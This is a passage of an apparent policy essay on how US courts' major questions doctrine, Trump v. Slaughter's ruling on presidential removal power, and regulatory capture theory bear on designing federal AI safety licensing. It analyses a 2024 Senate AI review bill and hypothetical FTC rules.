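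### From power plants to tariffs

The Court named and consolidated the major questions doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The agency decided the best system included shifting electricity generation away from coal. The Court accepted that the words could technically have this meaning, but it required "clear congressional authorization" for a decision of such economic and political significance, and found none.

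In several other cases, officials also relied on broad words to claim a power that Congress had not mentioned. The Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) notes that the Court had refused to read a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt. It had also refused to read a power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as a power to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people.

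*Learning Resources* was about the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The act allows the President, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property, among other things. President Trump used it to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country and changed them repeatedly. At one point, the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

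On February 20, 2026, six justices held that the act does not authorize tariffs. All six relied on an ordinary reading of the text. The relevant provision lists nine powers but does not mention tariffs or duties, and the government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax.

Roberts, who wrote the main opinion, also relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined those passages. He gave four main reasons for requiring clear authorization:

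- The President claimed the power to tax any product from any country, at any rate and for any length of time.
- No President had used the act to impose tariffs in its nearly 50 years.
- The stakes were enormous. The government itself cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion.
- In other laws, Congress had granted tariff powers explicitly and limited them, for example to a rate of 15% for 150 days.

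The government argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because they exist to let the President respond to the unexpected. Roberts disagreed. Quoting a 1952 opinion, he wrote that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and he noted that the first emergency declared under IEEPA, over the Iranian hostage crisis, was still in force more than four decades later. He also wrote that a statute can address major problems without granting every major power. If a majority adopted this view, a President could not find a licensing power in vague emergency language, even after a serious AI disaster. Congress would have to grant that power expressly, as the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have tried to do with its emergency orders.

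### How strong the doctrine is now

The justices disagree about what the doctrine is. Gorsuch sees it as a way to protect Congress's exclusive power to make law, and he traces it to much older rules about delegated authority. In 1786, for instance, an English court held that a company of knife makers could not seize badly made forks. Parliament had given the company broad authority over its members but had not expressly authorized such seizures.

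Gorsuch's best practical argument is that Congress can more easily correct a court that reads a doubtful statute too narrowly than one that reads it too generously. After a narrow reading, Congress can pass a clearer statute, and a President who wants the power will presumably sign it, whereas after a generous reading, the President's veto may keep Congress from ever recovering the power. But a divided Congress may be unable to correct either mistake, and a narrow reading could then leave AI without a rule for a long time.

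Barrett thinks the major questions doctrine is simply part of reading a statute sensibly, because a reader who knows how Congress works would not expect it to hand over an enormous power in passing. *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) explains that on this view, clear authorization can come from history, practice and context as well as the statute's words. This gives an agency more ways to show that Congress authorized its action, but makes it harder to predict how a court will rule.

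Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, considered the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer. She had dissented in *West Virginia*, arguing that Congress uses broad language so that agencies can respond to new and big problems. Gorsuch accuses these justices of inconsistency, since they had read broad language generously in the cases on power plants, vaccines and student loans. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, Ronald Levin finds this criticism odd because judges often read one broad statute more generously than another when the contexts differ. Levin seems right, though the disagreement also shows how much a ruling depends on what the judge regards as relevant context.

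Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito. He argued that the act clearly authorizes tariffs, and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs in any case. Thomas went further in a separate dissent. According to Gorsuch's summary, Thomas believes Congress may give the President most of its powers, including the tariff power, without limit. This is surprising because Thomas joined the dissent in *Consumers' Research*. Part of the explanation may be his suggestion, highlighted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026), that the nondelegation doctrine is as much about due process as about Congress's lawmaking power.

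Levin concludes that the major questions doctrine may matter less than it seemed. Barrett now treats it as ordinary interpretation, and nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided the case differently without it. But counting only three justices understates the doctrine's support in a purely domestic case. In *Consumers' Research*, Kavanaugh wrote that courts presume Congress has not delegated major domestic decisions unless it clearly says so, and Thomas and Alito had joined earlier major questions rulings. Six justices might therefore apply some version of the doctrine to a domestic AI licensing rule.

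If a rule were based on national security, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito might decline to apply the doctrine, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might again find it unnecessary. That would give the government good reason to present AI rules as protection against foreign threats, whatever their main purpose. The argument might still fail, as it did when the government used it to defend the tariffs.

### Licensing AI models under an old statute

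Suppose the FTC announces that anyone releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must first get a license from the agency. It cites its general power to prevent "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and argues that releasing a dangerous model is unfair to the people it might harm.

The Federal Trade Commission Act would probably survive a nondelegation challenge. Congress has defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The Supreme Court has upheld some other laws that gave less guidance.

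The licensing rule would very likely fail under the major questions doctrine because it would let the FTC decide whether an industry's most important products could reach the market, under a statute that does not mention licensing AI models. Even judges who reject the doctrine might strike the rule down. Stopping a particular unfair practice is different from forbidding every release until the government gives permission, much as regulating imports is different from taxing them.

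The FTC would do better to claim less power. It could sue a developer for advertising safety tests it had never run, which would be an ordinary deception case. It could also argue that releasing a particular model without basic safeguards was unfair, if it had strong evidence that the release was likely to injure consumers. Neither case would require the court to find a new licensing system in the statute.

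IEEPA expressly allows the President to act through "licenses", but it covers only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A President might use it against a Chinese company's model, but would have more trouble reaching a model that an American company owns and sells to Americans. The act also has an exception for "informational materials". Del Terzo recounts how federal courts relied on that exception to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. An AI developer could argue that a model's weights are information too.

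### Whether a new statute would be enough

Some critics believe the doctrine would threaten even an agency that Congress created for the purpose. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), by two former FCC officials, makes this argument about a proposed digital regulator. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to an agency that licensed AI models.

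The argument starts from the vagueness of the word "major". In *West Virginia*, Gorsuch suggested that a question is major if it has great political significance, affects a significant part of the economy or requires billions of dollars in private spending. Many decisions about AI would qualify. Every important rule might then lead to years of litigation over the agency's power to make it, and the uncertainty could discourage investment in companies willing to meet higher safety standards.

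Congress can satisfy the major questions doctrine by stating clearly what power it is granting. In *West Virginia* and *Learning Resources*, the executive branch claimed a very large power under a statute that did not mention it. If Congress creates an office to review AI models and expressly lets it prohibit their release, a developer can hardly argue that Congress did not intend to grant that power. Brookings lists explicit legislation as a solution. But it goes too far when it warns that the doctrine could defeat "any effort by Congress" to regulate AI, because courts use the doctrine to interpret statutes, not to strike them down.

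TikTok's later history gives this reply some support. After the courts blocked the ban imposed under IEEPA, Congress passed a law specifically on apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court upheld it. But the challenge to that law was about free speech, not delegation, so the ruling is only indirect evidence of how an AI licensing law would fare.

Brookings makes a better objection, that Congress may be unable to pass anything so explicit. Its example is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which both officials worked on. Justice Scalia called that law a "model of ambiguity", and the officials say it needed the ambiguity to win enough votes.

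That same act contains the subsidy program that the Court upheld in *Consumers' Research*, so Congress can evidently leave a good deal open and still supply an intelligible principle. To satisfy the major questions doctrine, Congress mainly needs to be explicit about the largest powers, such as halting a release. It can be less specific about how to run a test or what a report should contain. The power to halt a release is probably also the hardest part of an AI bill for members to agree on.

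### The 2024 Senate bill

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a Senate bill, shows what a grant of authority written specifically for AI could look like. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced it that December with one other Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The review would work as follows:

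1. The office designs an evaluation of whether models increase chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It compares them with a baseline, which is what a person could do without such a model.
2. Before deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the developer runs this evaluation and sends in the results.
3. The office may start a review, which it must finish within 90 days.
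4. If the office finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security, it may prohibit deployment. It must explain its decision, and the developer can request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

A developer that violated the act could face fines of up to $1 million a day. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

The main power should survive a major questions challenge because the bill states that the head of the office "may prohibit deployment". The bill also resembles the tariff laws that Roberts contrasted with IEEPA, because it names the power explicitly and limits it by specifying the models, the risks and the procedure.

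The office could still lose in court if it exceeded those limits. The bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so the office could not use this power to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. It also could not require developers to test for other risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, unless the test concerned one of the five listed risks. Courts might settle these disputes through ordinary statutory interpretation, without applying the major questions doctrine.

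The bill is less clear about whether developers must wait for the office to finish its review. It bans the deployment of models that the office has already prohibited, but it does not expressly ban deployment during a review. It lets the Secretary set "timelines" for the evaluation and the developer's notice. If the Secretary used that power to hold back every frontier model for 90 days, a developer could argue that such an expensive delay needed clearer authorization. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill that says whether developers must wait.

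The bill would probably satisfy the nondelegation doctrine because Congress states a policy of reducing particular risks to national security and limits which models and risks the office may consider. But like California's SB 53, the bill does not specify how much risk is too much, so the office must decide.

The law on air quality had a similar gap, since "requisite to protect the public health" does not specify an acceptable number of deaths. The six justices in the *Consumers' Research* majority would therefore probably accept the Senate bill. Gorsuch might not, because the bill leaves a central policy choice to officials and enforces their decision with prison terms. Congress could strengthen the bill by requiring the office to find a substantial increase in the risk of mass casualties and to weigh that increase against the model's benefits.

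The bill's sponsors were more cautious about the compute threshold. The Secretary could recommend changes to it every two years, but only Congress could make them. This avoids almost any objection to delegation, but a dangerous model trained with less computation would not be covered until Congress acted. *Consumers' Research* suggests that Congress could safely be more flexible, for example by letting the office adjust the threshold using stated criteria about what models can do.

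### A statute to "make AI safe"

After a serious incident, Congress might quickly pass a one-sentence statute: "The Secretary of Commerce shall make AI safe." A statute like this would be easy to write but very hard to defend in court.

A court would struggle to find an intelligible principle in the sentence. The Secretary would have to decide which software counts as AI, which harms matter, how much risk is acceptable and how much safety should cost. The sentence resembles the law on codes of fair competition that the Court struck down in 1935, which also combined a vague aim with power over much of the economy. The government would reply that the Court has accepted phrases as broad as "public interest". But the justices relied on the rest of the statute to interpret those phrases, and this statute has no other text to rely on.

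Judges might still avoid striking the law down. Kagan wrote in *Consumers' Research* that courts should, if possible, read statutes in a way that makes them constitutional. In a 1980 case about workplace safety, four justices refused to assume that Congress had given the Secretary of Labor "unprecedented power over American industry" without a clear mandate. A court could similarly hold that "make AI safe" lets the Secretary of Commerce do nothing more forceful than publish guidance and run voluntary tests. The statute would then add little to what the Commerce Department can already do.

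The major questions doctrine would be another obstacle if the Secretary tried to license models under this sentence. Congress would have shown that it considered AI a serious problem without saying what the Secretary could do about it. The vaccine case is a close comparison. The statute there was much more detailed, but its power to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" still did not extend to a vaccine mandate for 84 million people.

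Adding words helps only if they are the right ones. "The Secretary may license, ban or tax any AI model" names the powers but gives no guidance on when to use them, so it would do badly under the nondelegation doctrine. "The Secretary shall protect the public from AI models that help people make biological weapons" gives some guidance but does not mention any power to stop a release. A better sentence would do both:

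> The Secretary may prohibit the release of a frontier model that substantially increases the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, after considering the model's benefits and any available safeguards.

This would probably pass both tests if it defined "frontier model". The Secretary would still have to decide what counts as a substantial increase, and Gorsuch might object to "substantial" for the same reason he objected to "feasible" in *Gundy*.

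## Presidential control of agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

Until 2026, Congress could assign an AI statute to a commission whose members the President could not fire over a policy disagreement. In Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled this out for agencies that write and enforce binding rules. Anyone designing an AI safety agency therefore has to assume that each new President can replace its leaders at once.

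### What independence means

The law firm Paul Weiss defines an independent agency as one where a statute limits the President's power to remove top officials for political reasons. The President needs a cause, usually related to the official's performance. According to Ballotpedia, a 2012 report by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, also described independence as freedom from political interference, "particularly removal by the President."

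This removal protection often comes with other features, but an agency can have any of them without it:

- Expertise. NIST employs many scientists, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose Secretary the President can fire at any time.
- Bipartisan membership. No more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members may belong to the same party. This limits whom the President can appoint, not whom the President can fire.
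- Separate funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau drew its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, and kept doing so after the Supreme Court ended its director's removal protection in 2020.

Removal protection does not guarantee expertise either. William Humphrey, whose firing led to the main precedent on independent agencies, seems to have joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) mostly because of party loyalty, as Justice Gorsuch recounts.

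### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

President Franklin Roosevelt fired Humphrey, a conservative Republican, two years into a seven-year term. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and Roosevelt alleged none of these. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It accepted that the President could fire "purely executive" officials, but said that the FTC acted partly like a legislature and partly like a court. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

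In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, for not fitting the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld her firing 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice Roberts argues that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who needs officials to help use it. The President is responsible for what they do and so must be able to remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases under them and sues companies, and the Court considers all of these executive tasks. Congress therefore cannot protect FTC commissioners from removal.

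The Constitution does not mention removal, so much of the dispute is about history. When the First Congress created the first departments in 1789, it debated the subject and wrote the laws assuming the President could fire the department heads. Roberts concludes that this power comes from the Constitution, so Congress cannot restrict it. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, replies in dissent that the House debated only whether the President had such a power, not whether Congress could limit it. She also points out that Congress and more than a dozen Presidents had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years.

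The ruling has one exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court refused 5–4 to let President Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while Cook's lawsuit continued. Trump had accused Cook of mortgage fraud. The majority said Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond. It also said the Federal Reserve follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had shielded from presidential control.

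The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal without cause. Chemerinsky (2026), in *A President Unbound*, stresses that the Court ruled on a narrower ground and did not decide whether Trump could fire Cook after giving her notice and a hearing.

An AI safety agency could hardly use this exception, because it has no predecessor from the 1790s. Congress could put AI safety under the Federal Reserve instead, but the majority does not answer Sotomayor's question about what happens to the exception if Congress adds functions that the early banks never had.

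### What this means for an AI commission

Some AI proposals assumed that Congress could make an agency independent of the President. In 2023, for example, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an "independent oversight body". Congress could still give such a body five members, staggered terms and seats for both parties. But if it issued licenses or penalties, the President could almost certainly fire any member for any reason.

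The delegation model shows why this might change Congress's choice. With R = 3, the average loss is 3 under a fixed rule. Under full delegation, the loss is the square of the preference gap, so it is 1 for an insulated agency with a gap of 1. If the agency instead follows the President, and each President is equally likely to bring a gap of 1 or 3, the loss is either 1 or 9. The average is 5, which is worse than the fixed rule. Full delegation would beat the fixed rule only if the chance of the larger gap were below 25%.

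Part of this loss comes from instability. The average gap is 2, and a constant gap of 2 would produce a loss of 4. Switching between gaps of 1 and 3 adds another 1, not counting what developers pay to rebuild their testing programs after each election.

Limiting the agency's discretion reduces the expected loss considerably. Suppose both kinds of President want stricter rules than Congress does. A cap of 2 on the agency's policy, which is the best cap for a gap of 1, reduces the expected loss to 2.67. The best cap for this mixture of Presidents is about 0.76, which reduces the loss to 2.2. So presidential control is a reason for Congress to delegate more narrowly, but in this example delegating is still better than writing a fixed rule.

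Insulation is also only as good as the officials it protects. If their preference gap is large, a presidential election will not correct it.

Gorsuch, who joined the majority, asks in a concurrence whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that Presidents would control them. He answers "maybe," because Congress has also given broad powers to ordinary executive agencies, but "very possibly not." As in the tariff case, he worries that a President's veto will keep Congress from taking the powers back, so he wants the courts to enforce the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more firmly. No other justice joined the concurrence, but it gives challengers to a broad AI statute the new argument that its powers would belong to the President and not to neutral experts. Torti (2026) argues in *Justice Gorsuch's Slaughter Opinion is a Direct Threat to Congress*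 that Congress should assert its own authority over the bureaucracy now.

An AI statute would at least avoid the old misunderstanding, because members of Congress who voted for it would know that they were giving its powers to the current President and every later one, including those they would not have chosen.

### One answerable official or a steadier agency

Roberts's practical argument for presidential control is that voters need to know whom to blame. Suppose an AI commission approves a model that later helps somebody attack a hospital network. The commissioners could blame each other, and the President could blame a predecessor for appointing them. The President's excuse is much weaker if the President can fire them all. Roberts adds that agencies insulated from the President are still subject to politics, because they tend to depend more on Congress. He cites a 2001 article by Kagan,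 who joined the dissent, for this point.

Sotomayor answers that the Constitution also values stability and impartiality. A President who fully controls an agency can use it to punish enemies and do favors for allies. This danger seems especially serious for frontier AI, where a few companies compete closely and one of them could lose its lead if it were delayed by several months. A President might want to hold back a critic's model or hurry a donor's through review. Gorsuch shares some of this concern and warns that a company out of favor might survive one agency's investigation but not pressure from several agencies that the White House coordinates.

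Both sides probably overstate how much removal protection did. Sotomayor herself notes that the FTC's priorities shifted from one administration to the next, and that Presidents could already influence it by choosing its chair and shaping its budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission's statute included no removal protection, yet the agency was generally just as independent in practice.

The accountability argument for presidential control is stronger for general rules than for individual decisions. Voters can judge a President whose agency requires too little testing, but they can hardly judge whether a particular model deserved to pass a biology test, especially if the agency keeps the results secret. Insulation from presidential control would be most valuable for these individual decisions, where favors are also easiest to hide.

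Presidents also influence rules before agencies publish them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews significant rules, generally did not review independent agencies' rules until President Trump extended its review to many of them in 2025. The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* (2026) calls this kind of oversight a positive result of *Slaughter*, though it describes the decision's overall consequences as "mixed and potentially troubling."

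White House review could catch an AI rule that costs far more than its drafters realized. But the 1993 order that governs this review normally allows up to 90 days. If an AI test needs updating every year, 90-day reviews of both the proposal and the final rule would take half of each year. Congress could set a shorter deadline in the statute.

### The staff below the leadership

*Slaughter* concerned principal officers, who run agencies and answer directly to the President. Inferior officers also exercise significant legal authority, but under a principal officer's supervision. Ordinary employees have less authority. If the Commerce Department had an AI office, the Secretary would be a principal officer, a chief evaluator who could order a new test would probably be an inferior officer, and most of the office's scientists would be employees.

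In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Congress may restrict the removal of inferior officers appointed by department heads. The *Slaughter* majority does not discuss that rule. In *Slaughter's Silence*, Bednar (2026) thinks the ruling properly covers only principal officers, but notes that Roberts writes of the President's "subordinates," a word that could include almost everyone in the executive branch.

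The first decisions since then have favored the staff. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes a July ruling that *Perkins* still protects the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, who supervised about 450 people. In October, another federal judge rejected the argument that the main civil service law takes away presidential power (Wagner, 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). On December 4, Wagner reported that in a third case, a judge had allowed a challenge to the firing of an immigration judge to proceed (2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

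But the question is not settled. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, ruled that the President could fire two other immigration judges at will. Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge* reports that a full federal appeals court agreed to review the decision, and CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* says the case could be significant for federal workers generally.

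The administration is also reducing job protection in other ways. An executive order strips protections from "policy" employees, completing a project from President Trump's first term (Law360, *Trump Signs Order Stripping 'Policy' Employee Protections*). Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that moves "tens of thousands" more positions into an exception for jobs that shape policy. A scientist who sets the danger threshold for a biology test might well hold such a job. Members of the appeals board have also lost their removal protection. Baker and colleagues, writing before the October and December rulings, doubted that employees could still get an impartial hearing there.

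These changes could weaken an AI agency's expertise. In Gailmard and Patty's model, officials study a subject partly because they expect to stay long enough to use what they learn. Evaluators with offers from AI companies would have even less reason to stay if an election could end their jobs.

Some evidence suggests that federal programs perform worse under political appointees. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) found that the George W. Bush administration's own grades were systematically lower for programs under politically appointed bureau chiefs than for those under career officials. Career chiefs had more experience in their bureaus and stayed longer, which explained part of the difference. However, Presidents may send appointees to programs that already have problems. The study also did not examine whether the President could fire the managers.

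More recent evidence concerns morale. Bednar compares a 2025 survey of federal employees with a similar one from 2024:

| Employees' answers | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with their job | 64% | 32.7% |
| Say their agency would not tolerate favoritism or political coercion | 56% | 25.2% |
| Believe they could report a legal violation without reprisal | 72% | 22.5% |

In the 2025 survey, 10.2% of respondents trusted their workplace's political leaders, while 79.5% trusted their colleagues. The differences are very large, but the two surveys worded at least one question differently and may have reached different kinds of employees. They also measure employees' opinions rather than agencies' performance. *Slaughter* came later, so it cannot have caused the decline, which Bednar attributes to the administration's wider treatment of the civil service. The third question matters most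 for AI safety because an evaluator who fears reprisal may not report that a superior ignored a dangerous result.

Relying on *Perkins*, an AI statute could have the Secretary of Commerce appoint a chief evaluator for a fixed term and allow the Secretary to remove that person only for misconduct or poor work. The evaluator would publish a finding on each model, with any dangerous details removed, before the Secretary decided what to do. The President would remain in control because the Secretary could overrule the finding, but the Secretary would have to do so openly. Publishing a finding might take only a few days. If the Supreme Court later abandoned *Perkins*, the duty to publish could survive without the job protection.

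### What Congress can still use

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several ways for Congress to limit presidential control without restricting removal. It warns that some could make an agency slower or stop it from acting.

| Tool | What it helps prevent | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum rule | One or two loyal members making every decision | No decisions while too many seats are empty |
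| Supermajority vote | Rules that only the President's party supports | Time to win votes from the other party |
| Senate confirmation | Leaders whom the Senate finds unacceptable | Vacancies while the Senate considers nominees |
| Required procedures and records | Sudden or unexplained reversals | Extra work before each decision |
| Narrower powers | Use of AI powers for unrelated aims | A new law when a danger falls outside them |

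Suppose an AI commission has three members from the President's party and two from the other, and every decision needs four votes. The President's party then has to persuade at least one member of the other party. If the President fired both members of the other party, the remaining three could not reach four votes. The voting rule therefore replaces some of the protection that *Slaughter* removed.

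A quorum requirement constrains only a President who wants the commission to act. A President who opposes AI regulation could fire two members and nominate no replacements, leaving the commission without a quorum. Bednar points out that a President can now disable a commission by breaking its quorum.

An empty commission would block every new model if the statute required its approval before release, but would block none if developers could release models unless it objected. Congress should therefore specify what happens when the commission cannot act, for example by letting developers release models that pass the most recent approved tests. Releases could then continue, though the tests would gradually become outdated.

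The voting rule could also vary with the type of decision. A simple majority might be enough to update tests, since delay there is harmful and a bad test is fairly easy to replace. In an emergency, the chair alone might be able to halt a release for 14 days, with four votes needed to extend the halt. This would allow a fast response to a dangerous model but make it harder for a President to keep a critic's product off the market.

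*Slaughter* lets a President replace the people who run an agency, but the new leaders would still normally need notice-and-comment rulemaking to repeal a testing rule. They could stop enforcing the rule much sooner, and courts rarely order an agency to enforce its rules. Congress could let state attorneys general enforce the testing rule too.

Finally, Congress can still create an independent body without executive power. Roberts writes that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and he distinguishes the power to investigate and inform from the power to sue. An AI evaluation office could therefore have members protected from removal if it only tested models that developers volunteered and reported the results to Congress. It could work quickly because it would not need to make rules. But developers could refuse to take part. If the office's findings automatically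 stopped a release, a court might well decide that it was exercising executive power.

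## Regulatory capture: what it is, how to detect it and what reduces it

Like presidents, the companies an agency regulates may want it to depart from its statute. They have money and expertise, and a great deal to gain from a favorable rule. When they succeed at the public's expense, critics call the result regulatory capture, though they also often use the term for any rule that companies like.

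In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US Attorney General, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while gradually adopting the railroads' point of view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that the letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

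### A test for capture

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the regulated industry's interests, by the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs to show three things:

- A benchmark. The critic must state what the public interest requires, specifically enough that somebody could show the statement to be wrong.
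- A shift. Policy must have moved away from that benchmark and toward what the industry wants.
- A cause. The industry must have deliberately sought the shift, and its efforts must plausibly explain a good part of it.

Suppose an AI agency proposes 60 days to test each new model, and developers prefer 30. Whether developers have captured the agency depends on what happens next.

| What happens | Verdict |
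|---|---|
| Developers lobby for 30 days, but the agency keeps 60 | Lobbying without capture, because policy did not shift |
| Developers show that the tests take only two weeks, and the agency agrees to 30 days | Honest agreement, because the public loses nothing |
| The agency chooses 30 days using accurate data that only developers have | Reliance on industry data, which may still produce the best rule available |
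| Agency staff misread their own trial and choose 30 days | Error, because developers did not cause it |
| Developers repeatedly hide evidence that the tests need 50 days, and the agency chooses 30 | Capture |

Reliance on industry data is the hardest of these to judge. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty. In the model, the subject is so complex that even a perfectly public-spirited agency needs the companies' help. The agency's rules may then favor the industry and still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

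The public interest is also a difficult benchmark, because people disagree about what it is. On ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the statutes Congress has passed. If a law requires testing for biological risks and the agency accepts a test it knows to be useless, policy has clearly moved away from the benchmark. This approach works less well when the statute is vague, and it can't be used when there is no statute.

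Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose an AI testing rule would bring $10 billion a year in benefits and cost $4 billion a year. If industry influence destroys $3 billion of the benefits, the rule is still worth $3 billion a year to the public. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If industry influence destroys $7 billion, the public would be better off without the rule, and they call this strong capture. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture rare. If they are right, evidence of industry influence is usually a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it.

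### How an industry gets its way

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) explains why a small industry can defeat a much larger public. Suppose dropping a safety test would save five AI developers $60 million each, or $300 million in total, and expose 330 million people to expected harm worth $600 million. The harm would be twice the savings, but each person would lose less than $2, while each developer could spend millions on lobbying and still come out ahead. Most people would leave defending the test to somebody else, a collective action problem that *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* also describes.

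Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, add the problem of hidden information. In their model, Congress relies on an agency to learn how high a company's costs are. If the agency discovers that they are low, the company may offer officials favors, such as future jobs, to keep quiet so that it can go on earning generous profits. Congress can reward officials for reporting what they find. It can also make the company's profits depend less on the report, which gives the company less reason to offer favors.

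An AI agency that discovered a dangerous capability would have similarly valuable information. Congress could require it to send the raw test results to a second office, so that a developer would have to win over both the agency and that office. Moss and Carpenter describe a related argument that dividing oversight among several regulators makes collusion harder. But they warn that if the real problem is a lack of expertise, dividing oversight could make each regulator depend even more on the industry.

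A company can also overwhelm an agency without hiding anything. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, calls this "information capture" in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). An agency must consider every significant comment or risk losing in court, but nothing limits how much a commenter can send. If developers submit thousands of pages on a proposed hacking test, the staff may spend months answering them. Groups with small budgets stop following the details, so officials hear mainly from the developers.

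The law professor James Kwak describes a subtler mechanism, "cultural capture," in which regulators sincerely adopt an industry's outlook. They may identify with people in the industry, know them socially or admire their status. An AI evaluator might come to believe that only people who build models can understand the risks. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if companies deliberately promoted the outlook for their own benefit and the public suffered, which is very hard to prove.

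Finally, officials may expect to work for the industry later. This "revolving door" could make them lenient toward a future employer, or make them work harder on difficult cases to show their skill.

### Advantages that need no capture

Established companies can do well under regulation even if nobody influences the regulator. Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models an agency, like the Food and Drug Administration, deciding when it knows enough about a product to approve it. Approving a dangerous product would damage the agency's reputation, so it waits longer when it is less certain. Companies it already knows can therefore get faster approvals.

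A calculation shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose an agency approves a model once it thinks the chance of serious danger is below 1%. Based on past experience, its initial estimate is 5% for an established developer's model and 20% for a startup's. Safe models pass every round of tests, while dangerous ones have a 50% chance of passing each round. The agency's estimate falls below 1% after three clean rounds for the established developer's model, but only after five for the startup's. If each round takes two weeks, the startup waits four weeks longer, even though the agency applied the same standard to both and took no favors from either.

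The wait for testing might still harm competition. Congress could shorten it without lowering the standard by paying for extra test capacity for new companies. Rules against lobbying would not shorten the wait.

Historians have also mistaken popular decisions for captured ones. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition. Many scholars called this a classic case of capture, but Moss and Carpenter report that a closer study found essentially no evidence that broadcasters had improperly influenced the decision. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported it because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

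### Evidence from other agencies

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared the requests in almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 with how each rule changed between the proposal and the final version. Agencies tended to move rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction other groups wanted. This is good evidence of a shift toward industry, but it does not show that the public lost, because business commenters may have had better information.

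*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollutants. Before the agency published a proposal, industry had an average of 84 recorded contacts with it per rule, while public interest groups had 0.7. Industry also submitted about 81% of the comments, and public interest groups about 4%. Some of this contact was surely necessary, since only the companies knew how their plants worked. But the imbalance was greatest before the proposals were published, when most people could not know what the agency was planning.

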